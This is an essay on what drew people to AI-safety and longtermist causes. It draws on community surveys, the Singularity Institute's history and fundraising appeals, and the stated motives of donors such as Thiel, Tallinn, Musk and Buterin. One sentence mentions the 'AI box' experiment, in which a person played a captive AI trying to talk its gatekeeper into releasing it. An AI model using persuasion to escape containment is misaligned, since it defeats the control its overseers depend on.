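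Personal contacts brought many of the 2024 respondents into the movement, as did 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. People who join through these routes encounter much more of the argument than they would in a Harry Potter story. 80,000 Hours has long placed AI among the most pressing problems, so people who arrive through it meet the cause and the community together, and would find it hard to say later which had persuaded them.

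### What led people to work on the long-term future

Changing career for a cause takes more commitment than supporting it in a questionnaire. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of longtermist projects, surveyed people who were doing such work or seemed likely to. It selected respondents whose work it thought promising rather than posting an open invitation, and in some of its analysis it gave more weight to people whose work it expected to matter more.

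Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had influenced the people it considered most valuable, so it gave their answers more weight, whereas a pollster weights answers to match a population. If a respondent with a weight of 3 credits a book and another with a weight of 1 credits a friend, the book receives 75% of the credit instead of half. This weighting is sensible for a funder deciding what to pay for, but it is less useful for learning why the typical person does this work, because the result depends partly on the funder's opinion of people's careers.

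Respondents listed the top factors that had led them to the work, 867 in total. About 38% of these were particular organisations, written works, forums or people. Open Philanthropy traced 45% to 50% of the factors to effective altruism or its surroundings, so the movement was a major influence on these people but not the only one.

Some influences attract some people and put others off, and an average score can hide this. If one person scores an organisation at −1 because it nearly drove him away, and another scores it at 3 because it changed her life, its average is 1. A second organisation that two people both found mildly helpful and scored at 1 has the same average. A funder that looked only at averages would treat the two alike, although the first is alienating people it might have recruited.

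The answers were not anonymous, and many respondents might ask the organisation reading them for money. Few would write that they took up AI safety to impress a friend or because it paid better than a university post. They also had some reason to speak well of projects the organisation funded. They had less incentive to misreport plain facts, such as which book they read first, so the survey is better evidence of how people came to the cause than of their motives.

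*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg 2024) reported two smaller surveys by the company AE Studio, one of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and one of effective altruists in general. About 375 people responded in total. Rethink Priorities objected to how the company gathered its sample, which is a serious objection to any claim about what effective altruists as a whole believe. The EA Survey's sample is also self-selected, but it is much larger, and Rethink Priorities has repeated the survey for years, so its results can at least be compared from year to year.

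### Is longtermism needed?

Several writers within the movement reject the assumption, common among critics and admirers, that people work to prevent extinction because they are longtermists. Under that assumption, supporters are motivated by the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and someone who doesn't care about those people has no reason to join.

Alexander argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) that fear for people now alive is enough reason to try to prevent extinction, without any theory about the distant future. An AI that killed everyone within a few decades would kill the reader, the reader's friends and their children. He thought longtermists and people who care only about the present would rarely disagree in practice, and that talk of the far future makes an ordinary fear sound exotic. In the same year Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, proposed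 that effective altruists leave philosophy out of their pitch. In his view, a person who accepts at least a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance from engineered disease, already has enough reason to act.

In February 2026, a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median estimate of a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.39% a year. Americans in their late twenties and early thirties have recently died at a rate of roughly 0.15% a year from all causes. If the leaders are right and the bad outcome is usually fatal, AI is a bigger threat to a healthy thirty-year-old than all other causes of death combined.

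That calculation has two weak points. First, permanent disempowerment need not kill anybody, so part of the 25% is not a risk of death. A person who cares only about people now alive would still mind losing control to machines, but perhaps less than dying. Second, people seldom become leaders of AI-safety organisations unless they already think the risk is high, so their estimates are better evidence of why they do the work than of how large the danger is.

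A harder objection is that the money might save more people alive today if spent elsewhere. If $1 billion lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, at $1,250 each. Malaria charities save a life for something like $5,000, so work on extinction would be the better use of money even if future people count for nothing. But if $1 billion lowered the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each, and someone who cares only about the present should buy malaria nets. The two options are equal at 0.0025 percentage points per billion dollars.

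Nobody knows whether work on extinction risk reduces that risk enough to beat malaria nets when only people alive today are counted. Longtermists don't need to know, or at least need a much less precise estimate, because they also count future people. If the future would hold a thousand times as many people as are alive today, the work would beat malaria nets with a reduction in risk about a thousand times smaller. So fear for people alive today is enough to justify caring about AI, and it may be enough to justify working on it. Whether it justifies putting AI ahead of every other good cause depends on how much the work reduces the risk, which people can only guess.

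In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, would already justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do. They say longtermism would justify spending even more, but they doubt that voters would agree to pay for it or should be made to.

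These writers all discuss what would be a good enough reason to support these causes. The surveys provide some evidence about which reasons actually motivate supporters.

LessWrong readers identify only moderately with longtermism. In 2023 Screwtape asked them how strongly they identified with various labels on a scale from 1 to 7. "Rationalist" averaged 5.4 and "longtermist" 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. About 43% placed themselves above the midpoint on longtermism and 35% below it. Yet on average the same readers thought it had been good for the world that the site had come to have so much AI alignment content (6.7 out of 10). Some of them must value the work on AI without thinking of themselves as longtermists. Others may have held longtermist views but been reluctant to use the name, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier and its founder had been a prominent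 backer of longtermist projects.

The changes over time also favour Alexander's account. Between 2011 and 2024, the share of consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, stayed at about 62%, and the share signed up for cryonics hardly changed. Over the same period, the expected date of the Singularity came forward by forty years, and the share of respondents working or studying in AI roughly quadrupled. If respondents' values stayed the same while their forecasts changed, new beliefs about the world are the more natural explanation for their greater involvement in AI. This evidence is only suggestive, because consequentialism is not the same as longtermism, the AI industry has grown enormously and would have hired more programmers from any website, and most of the 2024 respondents did not take part in 2011.

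The evidence from effective altruists points the other way, at least for the years before 2019. Many of those who changed cause did so when few people outside the movement expected dangerous AI soon, and most of them moved towards what the survey called the long-term future. The people Open Philanthropy surveyed a year later also worked in a field that defined itself by longtermism. The argument for longtermism was so central to the movement's books and talks that it very likely persuaded some people. But the survey put AI and engineered pandemics in the same category as the far future, so respondents who were simply afraid of a pandemic had no other category to choose.

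Effective altruists continue to rate global poverty highly, which is another reason not to assume that they care only about the distant future. Many evidently care about people alive today and also take AI seriously. A survey could separate the motives by asking supporters of AI safety whether they would still support it if they learned that the danger could not arrive for two hundred years. Longtermists would still have their reason to support it, but people who fear for themselves and their children would not. The survey would also need to ask how much supporters would give up for it, since almost anyone will agree that people in the twenty-third century matter if agreeing requires no sacrifice.

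## How the Singularity Institute recruited supporters, 2000–2013

Many people who answered the LessWrong censuses first met these ideas through something that Singularity Institute staff wrote or organised. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that it had spent most of its first twelve years on "movement-building", by which he meant gathering a community of supporters and people it might one day hire as researchers. The Institute's documents show what it offered these people and how the offer changed, but not why any particular person accepted. Still, the Institute depended on gifts, so its staff had good reason to keep whatever wording brought in donations.

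### From building the Singularity to surviving it

At first the Institute offered people a part in causing the Singularity. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out the technology and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. He wanted to use open-source AI software to start an AI industry. In the message announcing the plan, he gave 2010 as the target date if work began soon.

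Yudkowsky founded the Institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In September the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list whether it meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000) that it would do neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that one course of action was clearly the most promising and that time was valuable. His reply would have given doubters little to discuss, though enthusiasts could join in at once.

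Safety was part of the plan from the start. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", meaning that it had benevolent aims. In spring 2001, when the Institute could first accept tax-deductible gifts, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). But he also wrote that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

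By 2004 the Institute was introducing the Singularity to strangers in much more neutral terms. The description that Nova (2004) quoted in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* begins with humanity becoming able to create minds smarter than its own, through better brains, links to computers or AI. This was close to Vinge's account, and a reader could take it as good or bad news.

The mission statement changed several times after that. In 2007 the aim was to develop a safe and stable AI that could modify itself. In 2010 the staff added that they wanted to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The 2013 version lists four activities. The last is building a smarter-than-human machine, which had been the Institute's whole purpose in 2000 and was now to be done "as necessary".

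The December 2012 newsletter simplifies the Institute's history by claiming that it had argued since its founding that self-improving AI was an existential risk. The word "Friendly" gives this claim some support, since it suggests concern about unfriendly machines, but Yudkowsky only stopped trusting in the natural goodness of intelligent minds in the early 2000s. People who joined in 2000 were asked to help build something, and their reasons may have differed from those of people who joined in 2010 to prevent a disaster.

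### The mailing list and the volunteers

Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, was better for finding committed people than for persuading newcomers. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling ideas about the future can be. In April 2003, six years before LessWrong opened, he told subscribers that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talent.

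The Institute appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and opened a volunteer mailing list the next month. Some volunteers stayed for years. Volunteer Michael Anissimov became advocacy director in 2004 and media director in 2009. He left the staff in January 2013 and, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), went back to volunteering. Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Institute, took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments in 2005, in which Yudkowsky played a captive AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it.

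The staff also went to transhumanist gatherings. They sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and spoke at a life-extension conference and to the Terasem Foundation in 2005. Audiences there already hoped to live much longer, and a speaker could argue that superintelligence might make that possible or prevent it.

The Singularity Institute started summer internships in 2008 and a Visiting Fellows programme in 2009. Fellows ranged from undergraduates to people with doctorates, and came for two or three months to work on questions about AI. According to Timelines Wiki, many of them came through LessWrong. Kaj Sotala, a fellow from April to July 2010, was a researcher at the Institute by 2012. The Institute had seven research associates by the end of 2011 and named four more a year later. One of the four, the Google programmer Mihály Bárász, had also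 attended its November 2012 research workshop and provided matching funds for that winter's appeal.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute aimed the Summits at a much wider public. The Singularity Summit (2009) press release described the conference as devoted to understanding increasing intelligence and accelerating change, and promised talks by leading researchers and networking with business leaders. RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012) advertised robotics, regenerative medicine, AI and links between brains and computers. These topics were closer to Kurzweil's Singularity, which concerned technology in general, than to the runaway machine that Good had described.

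| Summit | Place | Attendance, as the organisers gave it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford University | no figure |
| September 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area | no figure |
| October 2008 | San Jose | no figure |
| October 2009 | New York | no figure |
| August 2010 | San Francisco | over 600 |
| October 2011 | New York | more than 900 |
| October 2012 | San Francisco | over 800 expected |

The Institute tended to round up attendance at its Singularity Summit. Its president wrote in the *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) that the Summit attracted about 1,000 people, although the latest one had drawn little more than 600. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, repeated the figure of 1,000 when it announced a talk by Institute visitors in December 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page gives a lower figure of "over 800".

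Attendance is also a poor measure of support. Past speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The magician and sceptic James Randi spoke at the 2010 Summit, and Ken Jennings, the quiz champion whom IBM's Watson computer had beaten that February, spoke in 2011. Someone could easily pay to hear these speakers without caring about extinction. An early ticket for 2011 cost $385, according to a LessWrong commenter, so most of those who came were at least seriously curious or had business reasons to attend.

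### Essays on how to think

Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong were mostly about reasoning. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists, among items still to be added, a ban on discussing the Institute and Friendly AI when LessWrong opened. Newcomers in those first weeks would have seen the site as a place to learn to think better that promoted no cause.

The essays could still prepare readers for the cause. A commenter in 2010 said the site was partly meant to help people overcome the "absurdity heuristic", the habit of dismissing an idea because it sounds silly. The prediction that a machine may wipe out humanity sounds silly to many people, so it benefits greatly from that lesson. It is hard to call this a trick, since people do reject true ideas for sounding silly, and Yudkowsky was open about his views on AI. But readers who learned to distrust their sense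 of the absurd also lost one way of rejecting bad ideas.

The December 2012 newsletter profiles one person who took this route. Ethan Dickinson discovered rationality through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, grew more interested over several years, and then volunteered to transcribe talks from the 2012 Summit. One of them, by Julia Galef on training people to reason better, moved him to tears. He also described using science fiction to imagine futures much better and much worse than most people expect. The newsletter's editors chose him, and volunteers with less interesting stories were less likely to be featured.

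### What the appeals promised

The Institute raised money mainly through matched challenges, in which large donors promised to equal every gift up to a limit. The investor Peter Thiel backed the first, worth up to $100,000, in the winter of 2005–06. Anissimov wrote the appeal for the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, which ran from December 2010 to January 2011, and the staff followed it with *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). Both appeals drew on hope, danger and value for money, but in very different proportions.

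| | Winter 2010–11 | Summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Smarter machines could change the world as much as human intelligence did, "for better" | Research could help bring about AI that is friendly to people |
| Danger | The change could also be "for worse", and there is only one chance to get it right | AI could be hostile; a journalist wants serious discussion in place of robot-apocalypse jokes |
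| Value for money | "Optimal philanthropy", the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar; matched gifts | Doubled impact; a small budget with high leverage; a long list of achievements |

Anissimov first asked whether the reader was interested in optimal philanthropy, then explained the intelligence explosion. He asked donors to encourage "a favorable outcome", but did not mention extinction or offer cures for disease or ageing. The summer appeal had even less about the future and more about the organisation, including seven research papers, a training camp and new Summits in Australia and Salt Lake City. In both appeals, the strongest warnings of danger came from the donors the staff quoted, Thiel and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn.

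The appeal's lack of alarm doesn't prove that donors weren't alarmed. Early in the winter challenge, a LessWrong reader estimated that gifts announced on that site came to about $6,700, when the official total was $8,500. If that is roughly right, most of the early money came from people who already knew the argument about extinction and needed only a reason to give now and to the Institute.

Some supporters disliked the urgency of the Institute's appeals. In summer 2011 one reader complained that phrases such as "now is your chance" created an artificial sense of urgency, but donated anyway. The complaint had merit, since the Institute later extended a deadline. In December 2012 it told supporters that its next matching challenge would end on 5 January. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) gave the deadline as 20 January and reported that the appeal had raised $93,000 of its $115,000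 target. The appeal met the target and brought in $230,000, including the matching money.

The bigger weakness was in the claim about value. By December 2011, the Institute had spent a year asking for money based on an argument that its staff thought still needed to be written up properly. Anissimov invoked optimal philanthropy in December 2010, but the summer 2011 appeal and the December 2011 appeal, Louie Helm's *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), both list publishing the case for existential-risk reduction as optimal philanthropy among the plans for the coming year.

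Donors who care about the value of their gifts will check it. In a comment on Helm's appeal, a reader recommended an interview by the charity evaluator GiveWell and concluded from it that the Institute had no immediate plans for new money. Muehlhauser replied that the interview was out of date and did not represent the Institute's positions well. Helm said GiveWell had interviewed an unsuitable person. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky then explained that the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and a colleague had corrected the notes before publication. Helm thanked him and admitted he hadn't known this.

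### The quarrel of 2010

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics argued on LessWrong that the Institute was driving away the people it needed. He reasoned in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that listeners judge a cause partly by the people who speak for it. If someone known for worrying about extinction also makes claims that sound incredible, listeners will think less of that concern, even if the claims are true. They will react more strongly if the speaker seems to be seeking status. Others will then avoid the subject for fear of being associated with such people.

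The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that, if a meteorite killed him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Most of the able people the student had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student concluded that giving to the Institute did more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold their money until it made its staff take more care.

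Shulman disagreed and thought the Institute's overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive. The student understood Vassar to believe that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting, and invited him to correct this if it was wrong. If Vassar did believe this, it was a bad view for the head of a movement, because nobody can check every alarming claim and ignoring people who sound grandiose is a sensible way to save time.

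Several commenters agreed with the student. One said that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had convinced him that technological risks deserved far more attention, but he hesitated to be associated with LessWrong after seeing how Roko was treated there. Roko, a regular, had left that summer after a dispute over one of his posts. Two others compared LessWrong with the sociologist Eileen Barker's list of the marks of a cult, and one concluded that it probably was a cult while the other concluded that it probably wasn't.

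Two days or so later the student turned to the Institute's claims. In *Other Existential Risks* (2010) he took it to be saying that AI was the best place for an organisation like itself to work against extinction, and that a gift to it was the cheapest way for a donor to do so. Showing this would require a comparison with work on other dangers, and he knew of none that the Institute had published. He went through the usual arguments for putting AI first:

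- **Superintelligence may arrive within decades.** He accepted that this would settle the matter if it were true, but saw no good reason to be confident of it.
- **A friendly superintelligence would deal with the other risks.** It might come too late to help with them.
- **Humanity must solve the problem eventually.** Working on it now could still cost the chance to stop a nearer catastrophe.
- **Few people work on it.** Few people work on any risk of extinction, and some problems are neglected because nobody can do anything about them.

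He also objected to an appeal to the superior rationality of LessWrong's writers. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, left mathematics to campaign for human survival but achieved very little.

Shulman replied that more time remained before 2100 than had passed since AI research began, and that computers would very probably keep getting faster. Cheaper computing would let researchers run more experiments and would draw more people into the field. He also argued that AI was more neglected than other risks, which benefit from money meant for smaller disasters. Governments fund defences against engineered diseases because an ordinary outbreak could kill many people, and some of that work would help against a disease able to kill everyone. AI had hardly any such funding in 2010. Another reader added that an extra dollar might be best spent on AI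 even if it wasn't the biggest risk (*Other Existential Risks*).

I think Shulman had the stronger argument about neglect, and his expectations about computing have held up well. But the student had asked for a comparison, and Shulman gave only reasons to take AI seriously. That October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the student admitted that his posts had communicated badly, even though he had been lecturing others about communication. In 2014 he added a note to the first post saying that its picture of the Institute had been somewhat unrepresentative and that its criticisms no longer applied.

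By then the Institute had changed a good deal. Its 2011 appeals promised greater transparency, it published a strategic plan that August, and it began monthly newsletters in 2012. Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and worked on relations with donors. Rationality teaching moved to the separate Center for Applied Rationality. These changes were not all the student's doing, since GiveWell was pressing for better evidence and ordinary supporters were worried too. *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a LessWrong post of March 2011, warned that a good reputation was needed to raise money and to get people to read Yudkowsky's essays. In January 2012 LessWrong readers were still discussing a post titled "The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem".

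### Selling the Summit and the name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The university, which Kurzweil had co-founded, teaches business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies. It planned to broaden the Summit to cover its own subjects, such as energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute began to study self-improving AI.

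He told supporters that the movement was now large enough for the Institute to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. The sale could help pay for them, but it also gave donors reason to ask why the Institute still needed their money. The staff explained in *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, not daily operations.

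The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January. Timelines Wiki says the new name was meant to reflect its focus on research. According to MIRI (2013), however, the Institute had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. It chose this particular name because researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and because universities and research institutes tend to have very general names. Two years earlier, Vassar had reportedly written off people who reacted to the Institute's image, but the Institute was now choosing a name to suit them.

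The new website put research on the home page and had pages for people who wanted to become volunteers, interns or fellows (MIRI). Yudkowsky has since written that the word "Singularity" picked up "unsavory connotations", and advises his readers to forget it.

### Did the word attract more people than it put off?

The Singularity Summits are the best evidence that the Singularity Institute attracted people. Hundreds paid to attend a conference with "Singularity" in its title, journalists covered it, and another organisation bought the brand. But the Summits presented a hopeful and very general idea of the future, and nobody seems to have recorded how many attendees later gave money or worked on AI safety.

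LessWrong probably produced more committed supporters, largely without using the word "Singularity". Its readers came for the essays or the Harry Potter story, and the 2012 census suggests that many never adopted the Institute's main concern.

The people it put off are harder to count because they left no record. The student's acquaintances were a small group of mathematicians, and MIRI did not say how many researchers it had consulted. Chalmers (2016) observed that discussion of the Singularity had mostly taken place outside universities. He regretted the academic resistance to the idea and suggested that its speculative flavour might explain it. But the idea had attracted at least one eminent philosopher, Chalmers himself, who had spoken at a Summit and had help from Institute staff with his paper on the subject.

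Whether the word "Singularity" was worth keeping also depended on whom the Institute wanted to recruit. The organisers of the October 2012 Summit expected over 800 people, while the research workshop the next month had four participants. A name that attracted 800 curious visitors but put off two good mathematicians would have helped the Institute while it was building an audience, but seriously handicapped it once it needed mathematicians. I suspect the name helped until about 2010 and did more harm than good after that.

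Better records could test this guess. The Institute does not seem to have published the number of SL4 subscribers or Visiting Fellows, or its market research results. Comparing gifts and job applications before and after January 2013 would help only a little, because the name changed just as the Institute gave up the Summit, moved its money into research and passed its rationality teaching to another organisation.

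## What donors say about why they give

The Singularity Institute sold its Summit and its name partly to pay researchers. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it still depends on donations. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists supporters who have given at least $5,000 and want to be recognized, with totals as of 30 April 2026. It has about 180 names, while MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history.

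| Contributor | Total given |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1 million |

All these totals except the Thiel Foundation's include matching funds that the gifts attracted. Open Philanthropy has given more than the next eight donors combined. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, supplies most of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away, so some names in the table share a source of money. MIRI publishes no grand total, so the list can't show what share of its income came from each donor.

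The list also leaves out a donor who may have given more than anyone on it. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced an investor's gift of cryptocurrency, which the institute sold for $15,592,829. The same investor had given $1.01 million in 2017, for a total of about $16.6 million. MIRI did not name the donor, and the only clue to the motive is in the terms of the gift. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it a year until the end of 2024, and the other $5.6 million only from 2025. These terms suggest that whoever set them expected the work to matter for at least five more years.

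### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005, according to a book about OpenAI quoted by Gizmodo. In May 2007 he backed a $400,000 matching challenge for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). AI was one of several interests. In 2006 he promised $3.5 million for research against ageing, 35 times what he had offered to match for the Institute the winter before. Biology laboratories cost more than a few theorists, so the sums are only a rough guide to how much he cared about each cause.

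In December 2010 Peter Thiel invited a couple of hundred wealthy people to hear short talks from eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, a group trying to reverse ageing and one planning self-governing cities at sea. He offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, he admitted that the groups might sound "really weird and really strange", and argued that anything truly new will. He wanted technology that makes the best things dramatically better, rather than more copies of what already works. The Foresight Institute, another of the eight, reprinted an interview in which he said that people who had made money in technology could sensibly give some of it to technology-oriented non-profits.

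His endorsement in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* reads like an investor's. He asked where a small amount could make a big difference and called giving to the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". He also said he wanted AI to be friendly to humans. Fortune (2014) gave another motive, writing that he "crafts his gifts to make a point".

By then Thiel was losing patience with the Institute. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) has a transcript of the January 2023 Oxford Union talk in which he explained why. He remembered the Institute as utopian and "accelerationist", with a little caution. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and it had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism to something Luddite. As evidence, he read out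 an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, but his later writing is just as bleak.

Thiel may remember the story as simpler than it was. The 2007 challenge was for safe systems, and the Institute had stopped describing itself as the builder of the Singularity well before 2015. A LessWrong reader who shared the speech in *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* complained that Thiel had grossly misquoted a paper by Bostrom, so his summaries of other people's views need checking. Still, he had already expressed the preference for speed that he claimed in 2023 in his 2010 talk, so he didn't invent it to justify leaving.

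Thiel sounded less certain on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024. He said he disliked effective altruists and "luddites" but they were winning the arguments. He said that if the most positive story on offer had humans heading for the glue factory like a horse, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. But he thought global control of AI computing sounded even worse than the danger. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post containing the transcript, notes that Thiel had invested in both OpenAI and DeepMind, and credits him with arguing fairly against his own interests. Gizmodo has since reported that Thiel suggested the Antichrist might be someone like Yudkowsky.

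Thiel's fear that progress will stop has not changed. The Nation (2025), summarising an interview he gave to the New York Times, described his long-standing worry that Western civilisation has been stagnating since the 1970s. Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so Thiel and MIRI may fear different disasters. He funded the Institute while he thought it would speed up progress, and lost interest when he thought it wanted to slow progress down.

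### Tallinn, Musk and Buterin

From early on, Tallinn has given the danger of intelligent machines as his reason for donating. In Helm's December 2011 appeal, the Institute quoted him as saying that humans came to dominate the planet by being the most intelligent species, that they would cede "that crown to machines" this century, and that they had only one chance to get the transition right. He later co-founded two organisations that study such risks, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to Fortune (2020), he also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. That year he donated to a technology company he had once invested in, for a programme that did not focus on existential threats.

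But he was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. Someone might buy a stake in an AI laboratory because they fear extinction and want a say in how it behaves, or because they expect it to be worth a fortune. His warnings are somewhat more believable because rules that slowed the laboratories down would probably cost him money.

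Elon Musk came to the cause through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he recommended on Twitter in August 2014, writing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, saying he agreed with leading researchers that safety was important. According to Fortune, he also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute and was an early backer of OpenAI, which its founders meant as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Backing a counterweight implies concern about who controls the technology, so Musk's motives included distrust of particular AI companies several years before that became a common complaint. In 2023 he founded his own AI company, xAI.

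In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. That year he also made a far larger gift to the Future of Life Institute, using part of an enormous quantity of Shiba Inu tokens that the makers of that joke currency had sent him as a marketing stunt. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, values his gift to the institute at $500 million.

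Vitalik Buterin said in a post on X on 13 March 2026 that the institute he had funded had offered him a broad plan for reducing existential risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with public education, and that this had helped to motivate his gift, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Buterin Questions AI Strategy of Group He Funded*. He was uneasy about the institute's later turn to large-scale political action, though he supported some of its recent moves. He called what worried him "authoritarian", according to the headline of Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* He would rather fund open-source defences, such as secure hardware and early detection of pandemics, than depend on regulation.

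Buterin gave up less by donating tokens he had never asked for, and could hardly have sold in bulk without crashing their price, than by donating ether. His ether gift to MIRI is therefore better evidence of how seriously he took the danger. He also wrote his explanation five years later, when he wanted people to know that he and the institute had drifted apart, and this may have affected which parts of the original plan he mentioned.

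Buterin, like Thiel, objected to a group he had funded because it moved towards controlling the technology, but unlike Thiel he still wants to reduce the risks the group warned about.

### Words chosen for an appeal

The 2011 remarks by Thiel and Tallinn are easy to find because the Institute's staff put them in fundraising appeals. Thiel's quotation has four ellipses, and the staff added some words in brackets. The omitted parts may have been less flattering, or the staff may have cut them only for length. Either way, the staff chose the sentences most likely to persuade potential donors.

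Donors want to look good as much as survey respondents do. Some also own shares in companies that their warnings make sound important, which is one reason critics accuse wealthy supporters of acting from self-interest. A statement deserves more weight when the donor had some reason not to make it. Examples are Thiel's concession that the people he dislikes are winning the argument and Buterin's public criticism of an institute he had given a fortune to.

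### Small donors

Small donors have less to protect than large ones, but few have publicly explained why they give. About ten people announced gifts under the summer 2011 appeal, one did so under the December appeal, and one left a note on a more recent fundraising page for MIRI and the Center for AI Safety. Together they are roughly one in four hundred of MIRI's contributors. They were the kind of people who post comments on a forum, and most said how much they gave but not why.

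| Motive | What a donor wrote |
|---|---|
| Personal survival; care for people now alive | Giving is "a good investment if you want you and everyone you love" to survive |
| Care for people now alive or for future generations | $10,000 for "the most efficient way to do good" |
| Care for future generations or hope for a better future | $5,100 from someone with "a particular focus on the future" |
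| Belonging and status | Giving to two groups at once gives "double the fuzzies" |

The first and last of these come from the same note on the page *Prevent Artificial Life*, which had raised $15. "Fuzzies" is LessWrong slang for the warm feeling of having helped. The donor wanted to survive, wanted everyone else to survive, and enjoyed giving.

The person who gave $5,100 in 2011 said it was the whole balance of a bank account, and that they had given 26% of their gross income the year before. Other readers praised the donor, and one advised keeping enough money for small luxuries to be able to earn and give more later. That reader had once lived frugally and sent the Institute every spare dollar, but was now thinking of starting a rival charity.

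None of these donors mentioned using AI to cure disease or end poverty, although many people at the Summits had come to hear about that. No one in 2011 complained about AI companies, but the organiser of *Prevent Artificial Life* did, writing that the companies racing to build superintelligence admit they cannot control it.

The donors who put up the matching money were more candid about status. One reader asked why they didn't simply give the money anyway. Another suggested the motives were "status affiliation", feeling better about the gift, encouraging others and creating an event for people to talk about. A matching donor replied that if the appeal reached only 80% of its target, he would give 80% of his $1,100, have Microsoft match it, and spend the rest on a party. The Institute's list of matching donors also included "Clippy", a forum regular who posed as an AI that cares only about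 making paperclips, a stock example of a machine with disastrous aims. When someone asked how the gift could lead to more paperclips, another reader guessed that Clippy was making friends with people likely to be involved in the Singularity.

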